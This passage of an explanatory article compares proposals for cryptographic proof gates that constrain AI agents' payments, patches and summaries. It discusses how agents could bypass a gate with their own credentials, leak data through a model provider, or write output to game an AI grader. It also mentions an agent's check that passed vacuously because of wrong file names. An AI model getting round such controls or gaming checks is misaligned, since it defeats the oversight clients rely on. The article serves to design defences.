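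Rhodes and Kang, of the company AlphaBitCore, built a prototype and timed it on one machine. It added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, an overhead of 65.9% for a single small operation but 4.4% for a batch of 50 parallel ones. A typical record of eight events was 1.1 kilobytes, not counting saved inputs, which can be 10 to 100 times larger for agents that read long texts.

In tests with 10,000 trials per attack type, the checker rejected every record with a bypassed Gateway or altered events and accepted every untouched record. These results confirm that the code works as designed, but they don't cover an attacker who steals a signing key or acts without leaving a record.

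| | Ciliberto and colleagues | Gabbay | Rhodes and Kang |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is proved | every modelled outcome of the call satisfies the contract | the action and its data satisfy the rule | the Gateway allowed every recorded effect, and nobody altered the record |
| When | before each call | before each action | after the run, though the Gateway checks permissions before each action |
| Who can check | the Airlock; both parties can read its log of accepted proofs | anyone with the approved checking key | anyone with the contract, the record and the public keys |
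| What stays hidden | the agent's reasoning, and records outside the agent's view | private data, with a zero-knowledge proof | little, because a replay needs the inputs; a zero-knowledge version is future work |
| What the client trusts | the proof checker, the Airlock, the tool models and outside services | the compiler and the proof system | the Gateway, the Recorder, their keys and the completeness of the record |
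| Evidence so far | theorems checked in Lean | theorems on paper | theorems on paper and a prototype |

None of these guarantees depends on which model acted. A client who needs to know that would have to add provable inference.

### A payment, a patch and a summary

These methods are best suited to payments under a limit. If the limit is 2,000 euros and the ledger already contains reservations of 900 and 500, the agent can prove with a single addition that a payment of up to 600 is safe, but not one of 700. The reserved amounts count in full even if the merchants have charged less so far, because the remaining charges may still arrive.

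Proofs are only partly suited to checking software patches. A gate can require proofs that a patch cannot crash the program and that it leaves certain functions unchanged. Stating formally that the patch fixes the reported problem is harder, because users describe problems in ordinary language and somebody has to turn the description into a specification.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) tests agents on real software issues. In some settings the agents are given a specification, and in others they write one. Agents that were given a specification ran the verifier about 3.3 times per task, while agents whose only task was to write one ran it 5.1 to 6.1 times. The verifier can check whether an agent's proof is valid, but not whether the specification describes the right fix.

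The gate can cover some of the rest with tests. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that write security software under several layers of checks. Proofs rule out classes of error for all inputs. Known-answer tests compare particular outputs with published values, and other tests check whether the software can communicate with established programs such as OpenSSL. The agent should not control these tests. In Philipp's farm, one of the agents' own comparisons passed because its file names were wrong, so it compared no files.

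Little of what matters in a research summary can be stated formally. A gate can check that each quotation appears word for word in its source, that the agent read only permitted databases, and that it sent the summary only to the client. But the gate has no formula for checking whether the summary is fair, omits an important study, or misreads a result.

The contract could name a language model as an expert and require a passing grade from it. The agent would prove that the expert gave this grade, but the proof is only as informative as the expert's judgement. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a hotel could write its description, or an agent its summary, to get a good grade from the expert. They suggest limiting repeated attempts and testing experts on misleading examples before signing the contract.

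### True descriptions and closed exits

Even for payments and bookings, a proof is about the gate's records and models, which have to match the world. Suppose a hotel confirms a reservation and then cancels it. A record that means "the hotel confirmed this booking" is still true, but one that means "a room is waiting" is now false, and a proof based on it could release the agency's deposit for a trip with no hotel. The parties have to choose what the record means and find someone to guarantee it. A digital signature proves that the hotel sent the confirmation, but not that it will keep the room.

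The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a British research centre announced in November 2026, is working on this problem with a £2.4 million grant from the government agency ARIA. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a supplier whose agent makes claims about its production, emissions and finances based on confidential records. The centre wants to tie such data to its sources and let agents prove claims about it without revealing it. This could stop an agent from inventing data, but the source itself can record something false.

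Every action also has to pass through the gate. If the agent has its own password for the payment account, it can spend money that never appears in the ledger, and all the proofs about the ledger will still be valid. In the travel example, the agent never receives the passport file, and every tool that can send it records the recipient. Rhodes and Kang similarly give only the Effector the credentials for making changes. Less obviously, data also leaves through the company that runs the agent's language model, which receives everything the agent reads. If the contract does not allow that company to see the data, the model has to run somewhere else.

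### How much can people state?

The best argument for these proofs is that they don't depend on the agent's honesty. A hijacked or deceptive agent must pass the same gate as a careful one, and a more capable agent may find proofs faster but cannot prove a false statement. A client can replace the agent without reviewing the gate again. Strangers could then trade through agents that neither side has inspected, as the family and the agency do.

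Proofs are also easier to find now that AI can write ones that are millions of lines long. A proof about one payment or booking is usually far shorter, but the agent may have only seconds or minutes to find it.

The main objection is that most of what people want from agents, such as a pleasant holiday or a sensible summary, cannot be stated formally. An agent can satisfy every clause of a contract without providing what the user wanted. For example, a contract might require a flight and a hotel but not require their dates to match.

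One reply is that the contract only needs to state limits, such as how much the agent may spend and who may receive which documents, while people judge the rest as they do now. The same limits recur in many tasks, so experts can write and review them once. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules for payments, bookings and similar services, each with its own proofs. They also suggest AI assistants that draft clauses and look for absurd results the draft would permit, such as a hotel booking for the week after the flight home. The family could then correct the contract before signing it.

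This reply is convincing when harm can come only from a few well-defined actions. An agent that can spend at most 2,000 euros cannot empty a bank account, even if it plans the holiday badly. The reply is much weaker when the content of a permitted action can cause harm. An agent with permission to email a customer can send a damaging lie, and a clause about recipients won't stop it. A contract can also satisfy both parties while harming others, for example by enforcing a price-fixing agreement.

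No one yet knows how much useful work agents could do under such contracts. A gate that rejected every call would never allow a violation, so Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that experiments count completed tasks as well as violations. They also want to know whether agents find proofs in time, whether the contracts capture what people meant, and how many resources the whole system uses compared with other safeguards. None of the three proposals has been tested this way yet.
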